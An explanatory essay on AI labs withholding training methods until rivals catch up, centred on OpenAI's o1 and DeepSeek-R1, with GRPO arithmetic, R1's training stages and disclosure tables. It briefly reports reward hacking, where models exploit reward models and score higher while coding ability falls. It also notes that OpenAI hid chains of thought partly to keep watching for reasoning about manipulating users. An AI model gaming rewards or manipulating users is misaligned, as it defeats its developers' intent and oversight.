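# Publishing withheld AI training methods after competitors have caught up

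## What does it mean to withhold a training method until rivals catch up?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train one on huge amounts of text and then usually train it further on particular tasks. A company can sell access to the finished model for years without telling anyone how it became so good at mathematics, for example. A training insight is knowledge of how to train a more capable model. A recipe is a training insight in enough detail to follow, including the steps, the types of data, the rules for rewarding answers and the numerical settings.

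A company withholds a training method when it uses the method but keeps the insight behind it, or at least the recipe, secret. Often it does this only while the method gives it a lead, then publishes once a competitor's model can do the same things about as well. OpenAI's o1 and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known pair of models in this debate. The usual defence of publishing after a competitor catches up is that it can no longer change anything. Whether that is true depends on what the competitor has caught up with and how much the publisher releases.

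### Four layers of knowledge

A company can usually publish a method in parts. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguished the risk of spreading a general idea from the risk of spreading specific data, such as a blueprint. He added that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others repeat it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that AI researchers can choose how much to release, from the bare findings, through full results, code and training data, up to a finished model or a tool that a beginner could use. For a language model, it is convenient to divide what a company can release into four layers. Suppose a company has taught its chatbot to solve school algebra problems that earlier chatbots got wrong.

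1. That the result is possible. The company puts the chatbot on sale, and anyone who types in an algebra problem finds out that a language model can solve it.
2. The main idea. An engineer mentions in an interview that the model practised on problems with known answers and earned a reward for each correct one.
3. The detailed recipe. A technical report gives the number and difficulty of the problems, the order of the training stages, the scoring rule for an answer that is right but badly laid out, and the settings for each run.
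4. The code, data or weights. The company posts the training program, the problem set, or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the finished model) for anyone to download.

A company can hardly sell a capability while hiding that it exists, so the secrets behind a released product are the idea, the recipe and the files. The idea is probably the hardest to keep secret, since an employee who changes jobs can explain it in a sentence. The recipe is harder to remember because it contains many small decisions.

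Who benefits when a developer publishes its method may depend on whether it releases only the scientific insight or also the code and the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication has most effect on people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly skilled groups that fell just short of finding it. Code matters more to less skilled groups, because the skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter to anyone who understands the method but cannot pay for the training run.

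### Withholding as ordinary practice

Secrecy on the present scale is fairly new. In 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online. But the openness was never complete. Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) pointed out that few labs always published systems that others could run, and that labs often left out details needed for straightforward replication. The reasons were frequently practical or commercial.

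The best-documented tightening since then happened at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made its internal review of papers stricter and imposed a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind of AI that includes language models. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management blocked some papers altogether.

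DeepMind also held back research that wasn't about training methods. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the lab withheld work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind seems to have wanted to avoid embarrassment and friction with OpenAI, as well as to protect its training methods.

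These accounts come mostly from unnamed staff, but DeepMind did not dispute their main claims. It said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time, was more candid in an interview for *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). He said that under commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Nolan wrote about the rules again in August 2026, in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), and reported no loosening of them.

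Nolan wrote about the harm the publication rules may have done. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of technical staff, calculated that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. This is at most part of the explanation, because rivals were also offering large sums of cash and valuable stock, and staff complained of low morale and the turn towards products. But it fits the prediction in Bostrom's 2017 paper that secrecy makes hiring harder, because AI researchers like to work where they can publish and build their reputations. A lab that is struggling to hire has good reason to look for papers it can release without losing much of its competitive advantage.

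DeepMind is not unusual. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer released a curve showing how well successive Anthropic models predict text, after OpenAI had released its own. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "labs rarely share this kind of data". The curve is only a summary measure of the models, and labs presumably guard the methods used to train them more closely.

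### Acceleration harm and misuse harm

Commercial advantage explains much, perhaps most, of this secrecy. Two other reasons for withholding methods appeal to the public interest, and time affects them very differently.

The early discussion focused mainly on misuse harm, which occurs when somebody deliberately uses a technology to hurt others. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether researchers should delay publishing some AI findings, or not publish them at all, for security reasons. A year later, OpenAI initially withheld the weights of the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews.

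Acceleration harm occurs when AI capabilities arrive sooner and everyone has less time to prepare, even if nobody has bad intentions. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes several ways this can happen. Safety research is likely to be fairly open already, so extra openness speeds up the rest of AI research more, and safety work falls relatively behind. A leader with close rivals also loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling a finished system. It can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but in a tight race the delay may simply let a less careful developer finish first.

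Anthropic recently gave a reason of this kind for withholding information. The evaluation group METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A developer would have reason to make those cuts whether it was worried about its market share or about the pace of AI.

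Suppose a publisher's only serious rival would work out a method by June. Releasing it in January would save the rival about five months, while waiting until June would save it no time and so avoid the acceleration harm that runs through this rival. But for a fraudster who would never have worked out the method, waiting until June would only delay his use of it by five months. After that, he could benefit from it until someone built a defence or the knowledge became obsolete.

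Defences can take a long time to put in place. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. They contrast this with a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software patch can't change.

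The contrast in timing has exceptions. Losing a few months of lead could do permanent damage if the leader needed that time to pause. Publication also gives nothing to a would-be attacker who already has the knowledge, however long that knowledge stays dangerous. Bostrom expected extra openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and worried more about the tighter race. He also counted faster progress as partly a benefit, since it brings the good uses of AI sooner. For general training methods, though, acceleration is usually a more direct objection than misuse. A better way of teaching a model to reason helps chemists, accountants and fraudsters alike, so it affects the pace of AI more directly than it affects any one crime.

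### Why parity looks like the moment to publish

Once a rival has caught up, several reasons for keeping a training method secret seem to disappear, and the company sees less to lose by publishing than ever before. The method no longer sets its product apart, and the lead that secrecy protected has apparently gone. The researchers who did the work still want credit for it, and outside scientists still want to read it.

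People who think late publication harmless can put their case in three steps, which together make up the zero-effect argument:

1. A rival's model can already do what the publisher's model does.
2. The publisher's silence cannot take that ability away from the rival or from the rival's customers.
3. So silence protects nothing, and publishing the method does no harm.

They can add that secrets leak anyway. Albergotti reports that employees of the top labs often say people move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees. He says the retreat from open research is one of the things now slowing AI down, and that the slower pace "may be a good thing". Neither side put a number on the effect, but the disagreement matters because if secrecy does slow the field, publication presumably speeds it up.

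Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding part of it was futile. This was a fair criticism of OpenAI's policy, but it is weak evidence about withholding a training method. OpenAI had published research on GPT-2 and was withholding the larger model's weights, so the students showed that people who know the method can reproduce the weights.

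An argument similar to the zero-effect argument is that someone else will soon publish the same research. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave that consideration out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their worry is presumably that if three labs each publish because they expect the others to, the expectation brings about the result that was supposed to excuse it. This objection is strong when a lab is only predicting that a rival will publish, but much weaker when a rival has already posted the recipe.

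### Capability parity, knowledge parity and the open recipe

"The rival has caught up" can mean three things. Under capability parity, the rival's model performs as well as the publisher's on the tasks in question. Outsiders can check this by giving both models the same test. Under knowledge parity, the rival also knows a method as good as the publisher's, which outsiders usually cannot check. With an open recipe, anyone can read the method, whoever found it first.

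None of these guarantees the next. In the algebra example, a rival might match the chatbot's scores by spending far more on computing, or by training its own model on the chatbot's answers, which is called distillation. It would then have the capability without the scoring rule or the training stages that made the original cheap to build. Or the rival might have found an equally good method and kept it secret. Only those two companies would then know how to do it, though other developers would know it was possible.

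The zero-effect argument starts from capability parity, because test scores are what people can see, but its conclusion requires much more. Withholding the method protects nothing against a particular rival only if that rival has knowledge parity. It protects nothing against any developer only if there is an open recipe about as good as the withheld one, and other developers can find it and recognise its worth. Defenders of the argument often move from one claim to the next without saying so, perhaps because "they already have it" can naturally express all three. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against a similar mistake in debates about misuse, where people dismiss a risk because the most capable attackers could manage without the publication, and forget the many less capable ones who could not.

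A second publication may still have an effect when a recipe is already public. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already available. He had in mind adversaries searching through countless ways of doing harm, but developers face a search problem too. They can read far more proposed training methods than they can try, and a paper from a leading lab shows them which one worked at full scale. The added attention probably matters little for a famous recipe that the whole field has already copied, but it could be most of what the publication contributes if the method was buried among hundreds of others.

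## What was disclosed about reasoning models, and when?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 eleven months before R1 made the algorithm famous. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try problems and then adjusts it to make the kinds of answer that earned a reward more likely. Shao and colleagues introduced the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about mathematical reasoning. They designed it to be simpler and use fewer computing resources than proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers widely used for this kind of training.

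Anyone could read the paper, but in early 2024 little distinguished GRPO from the many other training methods available. DeepSeek later acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied R1, that its experiments at that time still relied heavily on supervised data (worked examples for a model to imitate), which take a long time to gather. So one piece of the detailed recipe was public before anyone had publicly shown what it could help build.

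### What OpenAI revealed about o1, and what it hid

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in the post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It had trained o1 to write out a long series of intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Customers could try a weaker version, o1-preview, that day. It solved about 45%, enough for outsiders to see the improvement over GPT-4o for themselves.

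OpenAI also disclosed the main idea. It wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought well. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for this training, and also as the model had more time to think about each answer. These results were probably more useful to rivals than the mention of reinforcement learning, which many labs already used. They gave labs deciding whether to pay for a much larger training run evidence that accuracy would keep improving, at least over the range OpenAI had tried.

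OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the rule for rewarding answers, the practice problems or the number of training steps. It published several complete chains of thought from o1-preview, in which the model caught its own mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones and changed its approach when it got stuck. OpenAI otherwise hid the raw chains and showed users a summary written by the model.

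OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding its model's chains of thought: user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It argued that a chain of thought might reveal a model's plan to manipulate its user, but only if the developer has not trained the chain to look good. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the chain this way, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished text. It admitted that the decision had disadvantages and did not say how much each reason mattered.

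The commercial reason is that raw chains make excellent training data. Version 1 of *DeepSeek-R1* later provided evidence of this by comparing two copies of an open model with 32 billion parameters. The copy trained on samples generated with R1 solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. A rival with a large supply of o1's chains could presumably have skipped much of the work of finding a recipe. In terms of the four layers, the hidden chains were closer to code, data and weights than to the main idea.

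For the next four months outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had done it. Some researchers tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Others tried search algorithms, which explore many partial solutions and pursue the promising ones. DeepSeek wrote that none of the published attempts had matched o1's general reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that researchers had no founding paper to work from and "were staring at potentially misleading blog posts".

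### Two companies publish on the same day

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights of R1, an experimental model called R1-Zero, and six smaller models trained on data generated with R1. The licence allowed other developers to train on R1's outputs, and the accompanying paper described the training method.

R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on a test of code editing (53.3% against 61.7%). DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because its researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The comparison suggests that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and fell a little short elsewhere.

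Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day, as Lambert noted in Interconnects. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME and described a method that also relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, without tree search or process reward models. It did not release the weights, and Kimi k1.5 drew far less attention than R1. But Kimi k1.5 matters for judging what R1's publication changed, because developers would have had Moonshot's account of how to train such a model that week even if DeepSeek had published nothing.

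### R1-Zero and the arithmetic of GRPO

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. R1-Zero was an experiment to see how much reinforcement learning alone could improve that model.

A fixed template required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The model wrote a group of answers to each training question, and a program scored every answer by simple rules. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that the program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. These checks determined the accuracy reward. Answers that kept the reasoning between the right markers earned a separate format reward.

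Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct. Many developers instead train a second neural network to score answers. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning problems because it found that, in large training runs, a model may learn to exploit the second network's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted.

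GRPO turns the scores into a training signal by comparing each answer with the others in its group. If the group contains *G* answers with rewards *r₁* to *r_G*, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

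Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one question and 4 of them are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (If all 16 also earn the format reward, it raises every score equally and cancels out.)

- The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

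The four large positive numbers and the twelve small negative ones add up to zero. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer, so if only 1 of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87. If all 16 were correct, or all 16 wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing about accuracy from the group. A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that its model solves some of the time.

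PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory. But GRPO was probably not the decisive part of the recipe. In a later comparison on a smaller model, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. Lambert had already argued in Interconnects that the rewards and the data mattered most, and that developers could replace many of the smaller details.

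The full GRPO formula also has two settings that limit how much training changes the model. The clip ratio limits how far a single round of training can push the model towards or away from an answer. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) coefficient sets the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Version 1 of *DeepSeek-R1* printed both as Greek letters without giving their values.

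According to version 1, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and it began revisiting its own steps, although no rule rewarded this. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to keep this ability while becoming pleasant to use. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and put it through four stages.

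1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected thousands of long, readable chains of thought and fine-tuned the base model on them, which means that the model learned to imitate them. Many came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept answers that were correct and legible, and people rewrote some in a more natural style. Another language model then used these as a pattern for rewriting more, and people checked the results.
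2. **First reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero procedure on this improved starting point. It added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the cost because people found the result easier to read.
3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This is rejection sampling. It gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on all of them, so the second-stage model served only to produce data.
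4. **Second reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek trained the new model on reasoning problems and general requests together. Rules still scored the reasoning problems. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek used neural reward models that judged helpfulness and harmlessness.

In January 2025, readers could see the order of these stages but not what each one achieved. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, gave scores for three intermediate models called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

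| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1, after the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2, after the first reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3, after rejection sampling and fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after the second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

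The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but considerably worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. Later stages restored the lost ability. R1 finished only about two points ahead of R1-Zero in mathematics, so most of the long procedure went into making a usable product. A developer that only wanted a model good at solving mathematics problems could have learned from this table that it might skip most of the stages.

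The *Nature* article also reports a score of 77.9% on AIME for R1-Zero, while version 1 reported 71.0%. Guo and colleagues describe a sharp improvement after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. A longer training run may therefore explain the difference.

*DeepSeek-R1* already included a full account of two failed approaches in version 1. Process reward models failed because a single step of reasoning is hard to define and hard to check, and because the model being trained can easily exploit the reward model. The kind of tree search that had mastered chess and Go struggled because text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game can. DeepSeek cautioned that other teams might still make these approaches work. Even so, researchers who had spent the autumn guessing at o1's method now had good reason to think it was less likely to be either of these.

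### How OpenAI responded

About a week after R1 came out, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X. He wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. His post was itself a small disclosure, because until then a reader could not tell whether DeepSeek had rediscovered OpenAI's approach or found a different one that scored equally well. Chen confirmed an overlap but didn't identify the shared ideas or say what else OpenAI knew.

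DeepSeek's work was only partly independent of OpenAI's. Its researchers had OpenAI's September post, so they knew that the result was possible and that reinforcement learning was central to it. They seem to have found the recipe themselves, and they later offered some evidence for this in the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released in August 2024, too early to have been trained on o1's reasoning. It then solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model.

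This supports the claim that the method works without borrowed chains of thought. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek had the idea before OpenAI announced o1, because the wording leaves it unclear whether the experiment took place before o1 came out or only the base model's release did.

In February 2025 OpenAI began showing users of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, a fuller account of the model's reasoning than o1's users had seen, though it still edited the text and hid the raw chain of thought. The timing suggests that R1 contributed to the change. Anyone could now read R1's complete chains, so OpenAI had less to protect by hiding what such reasoning looks like. If so, OpenAI disclosed more after a competitor had caught up, but what it disclosed concerned the model's outputs rather than its training.

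When DeepSeek released R1 in January, it published its version of a method that OpenAI, the leader, was still keeping secret. OpenAI responded with a compliment and a longer summary, but did not publish its own recipe. People sometimes treat R1 as the standard example of a method becoming public once the leader has lost its advantage, but the disclosure came from a follower. The effect of R1's release therefore can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published o1's recipe that month, because an open recipe existed by then and OpenAI could have added only whatever it knew that DeepSeek did not.

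### Three versions of the R1 paper

DeepSeek's disclosure was incomplete at first. The day after the release, Lambert listed in Interconnects what he still wanted to know. DeepSeek had said little about its training data, which he called "absolutely crucial". It had said that it added the rewards together but not how large each one was. He also wanted to know how DeepSeek had organised its computers, since reinforcement learning requires holding several models in memory and switching between writing answers, checking them and updating the model.

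The *Nature* article and its supplement, published eight months later on 17 September 2025, provided most of the answers, including many details missing from version 1.

| Detail | Version 1, January 2025 | *Nature*, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment) | Not given | 0.000003 for R1-Zero and the first reinforcement learning stage |
| KL coefficient | Symbol only | 0.001 |
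| Clip ratio | Symbol only | 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage |
| Answers per question in training | Symbol only | 16 |
| Training steps | "Thousands" for R1-Zero | 10,400 for R1-Zero and 1,700 for the second reinforcement learning stage |
| Balance of accuracy and format rewards | Not given | Equal weight |
| Data for the reward models | Based on an earlier DeepSeek model | 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for safety |
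| Intermediate models | Not given | Scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 |
| Computing cost | Not given | 294,000 dollars |

In January 2026 DeepSeek posted version 2 of *DeepSeek-R1*, which collected the new material in a single free document. Its passages on computing infrastructure, training data and the comparison between GRPO and PPO match the *Nature* supplement almost word for word. The additions in the table all date from September 2025, more than three months before version 2.

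Some of these numbers would have been easy to find by trial and error, but the clip ratio may not have been. Developers who use PPO commonly set it at about 0.2, so training stops rewarding further increases in an answer's likelihood once the update has made it 20% more likely than before. DeepSeek used 10, which raises the ceiling to eleven times the original likelihood. Guo and colleagues call the setting crucial. If it is too low, the signal from many tokens is lost and the model ends up worse, but if it is too high, training can become unstable. A developer working from version 1 would probably have started near 0.2 and might not have thought to try a value fifty times larger.

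Guo and colleagues also warned about reward hacking in the last stage. They used the neural reward models only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to it. The *Nature* supplement includes a graph of a run in which the reward kept climbing while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

The supplement also disclosed more about early failures. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and it advised other researchers to start with a large enough model. However, the same document reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, did improve, possibly because it specialized in mathematics.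 A small team that read only version 1 could have spent weeks repeating DeepSeek's failed experiments.

### What the 294,000 dollars paid for

R1's cost drew the most attention in the press. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek had revealed it for the first time. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours. The two reinforcement learning stages and other training for R1 took about 41,000 more, and making the fine-tuning data took 5,000. DeepSeek priced the total of 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, or $294,000.

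The figure is much less than the full cost of creating R1 from scratch. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American. The total also leaves out salaries, and the cost table has no entry for the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. The figure is best understood as the price of repeating the final runs for someone who already has the base model and knows exactly what to do. A competitor can still learn from it that turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model can be cheap compared with building the ordinary model.

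### Why the September details count as a late publication

The *Nature* additions are a late publication in the strict sense, unlike the original release of R1. DeepSeek had used these settings by January at the latest, but it left them out of version 1 and published them after other developers had spent eight months working on the same approach. By September, some of those developers had reproduced some of R1's results. Based on their work, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the article, told *Scientific American* that the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could reach very high performance.

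DeepSeek's motive seems to have been different from the one usually given to defend late publication, though. According to Scientific American, the team clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to referees' comments. Nothing in that account suggests that DeepSeek was waiting for competitors to catch up. It may have left the settings out in January because it was in a hurry or didn't think they mattered. The case is still useful for judging the effects of late publication, because a learning rate is equally helpful to readers whatever the publisher's reason for releasing it.

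DeepSeek has continued to withhold the training data, but it published samples and descriptions of the whole collection. Version 2 of *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reinforcement learning dataset of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and a set of general requests. It also explains how to build some of the data. For example, to test the model's code, DeepSeek had an earlier model write test cases for thousands of competition problems. It threw out any test that a correct program failed, then selected tests that caught programs known to be wrong. Readers can follow this procedure, but they have to produce the tests themselves.

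Even the descriptions leave gaps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total. Guo and colleagues say this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The published list has fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions, even counting 8,000 bug-fixing tasks that the text mentions separately. Perhaps R1-Zero used a larger set than R1 did, or perhaps the figures count different things, but an outsider can't tell.

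Less is known about the data used to train the base model. According to statements compiled in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books, and it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. Those descriptions are far too general for anyone to reconstruct the training data.

DeepSeek released code for running R1, but the *Nature* supplement describes the training software only in prose. The withheld training data is probably more valuable than the withheld code, because capable engineers can write a training program from a good description, and GRPO's formula has been public since 2024. But GRPO gets no accuracy signal from a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. A developer with all of DeepSeek's settings would therefore still have to find or write tens of thousands of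 questions of suitable difficulty, each with an answer that a program can check.

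## Who else has published after being matched, and what did they keep back?

Few late publications are as clear an example as that of DeepSeek's missing R1 settings. To recognise one, an outsider has to know when the developer first had the method, when others matched it, what the developer then published and what it kept back. Outsiders usually don't know the first date, because researchers seldom mention how long their company had used a method before they wrote about it.

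Google DeepMind's reported embargo would routinely delay publications, and readers could hardly tell a delayed paper from new work. Publishing after being matched may therefore be more common than the visible cases suggest.

### Companies now describe less of their training

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models. Companies can score up to 100 points, one for each kind of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 for thirteen companies, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023.

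The size of that drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only 9 unchanged and deliberately made several stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. The indicators for training methods are better evidence because they stayed largely the same. About half of the companies disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier years. Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

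OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about data, computing, methods and cost. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may see their computing as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned all 34 points and was the only one to release code that outsiders could use to train its model. Wan and colleagues infer that secrecy is largely a choice, which seems right, although IBM presumably had a much smaller lead to protect.

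A company's total score is a poor guide to how much of its training recipe is public. DeepSeek scored only 32, partly because it disclosed almost nothing about how people use its models. The Index also covers only each company's flagship model, so it would leave out a paper explaining an older one. It can show that companies are withholding more about their current methods, which leaves them more to publish late, but it can't show how often they later publish them.

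In 2026, Google, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have published the full recipe for any of their earlier reasoning models. Anthropic's December statement covered the computing resources behind its Claude models, not how it trained them.

### OpenAI released a model but not its recipe

In August 2025, seven months after R1 matched o1 in mathematics, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their architecture in detail. Each layer of the larger model contains 128 small networks called experts, for example, and only four of them process any one token. OpenAI also disclosed that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

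OpenAI was much vaguer about how it had taught the models to reason. It wrote that it had used "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3". CoT RL is reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and o3 is the successor to o1. OpenAI said the models had trained on a wide range of problems from coding, mathematics, science and more, but it did not name the algorithm or give the reward rules, the number of problems or the number of training steps. The first version of the R1 paper had given far more detail about training a reasoning model. OpenAI also did not disclose when it had developed o3's improvements on o1, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone had matched them by August.

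OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, but gpt-oss, whose weights it released, shows its own in full. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore generate them in bulk as training data.

OpenAI also used a form of the parity argument to assess the release of gpt-oss-120b. It trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological tasks. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the copy, even without such training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

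Comparing capabilities makes sense for a release of weights, because people download a finished model and may already have an equivalent one. The comparison would be a weak argument for releasing the training method, because another developer could apply the method to a larger or better base model. OpenAI seems to have thought its methods were still worth protecting. In the same document, it called its training stack "field-leading". The phrase is partly advertising, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI believed its rivals knew as much about training as it did.

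### Late arrivals that published at once

Two other recent publications look similar but came from companies with little or no lead in reasoning models. One is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe work done largely at Meta. They don't say when Meta began using the methods, but the company probably had little to withhold, because their recipe, ScaleRL, combines techniques that other groups had already published and their training data was a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems.

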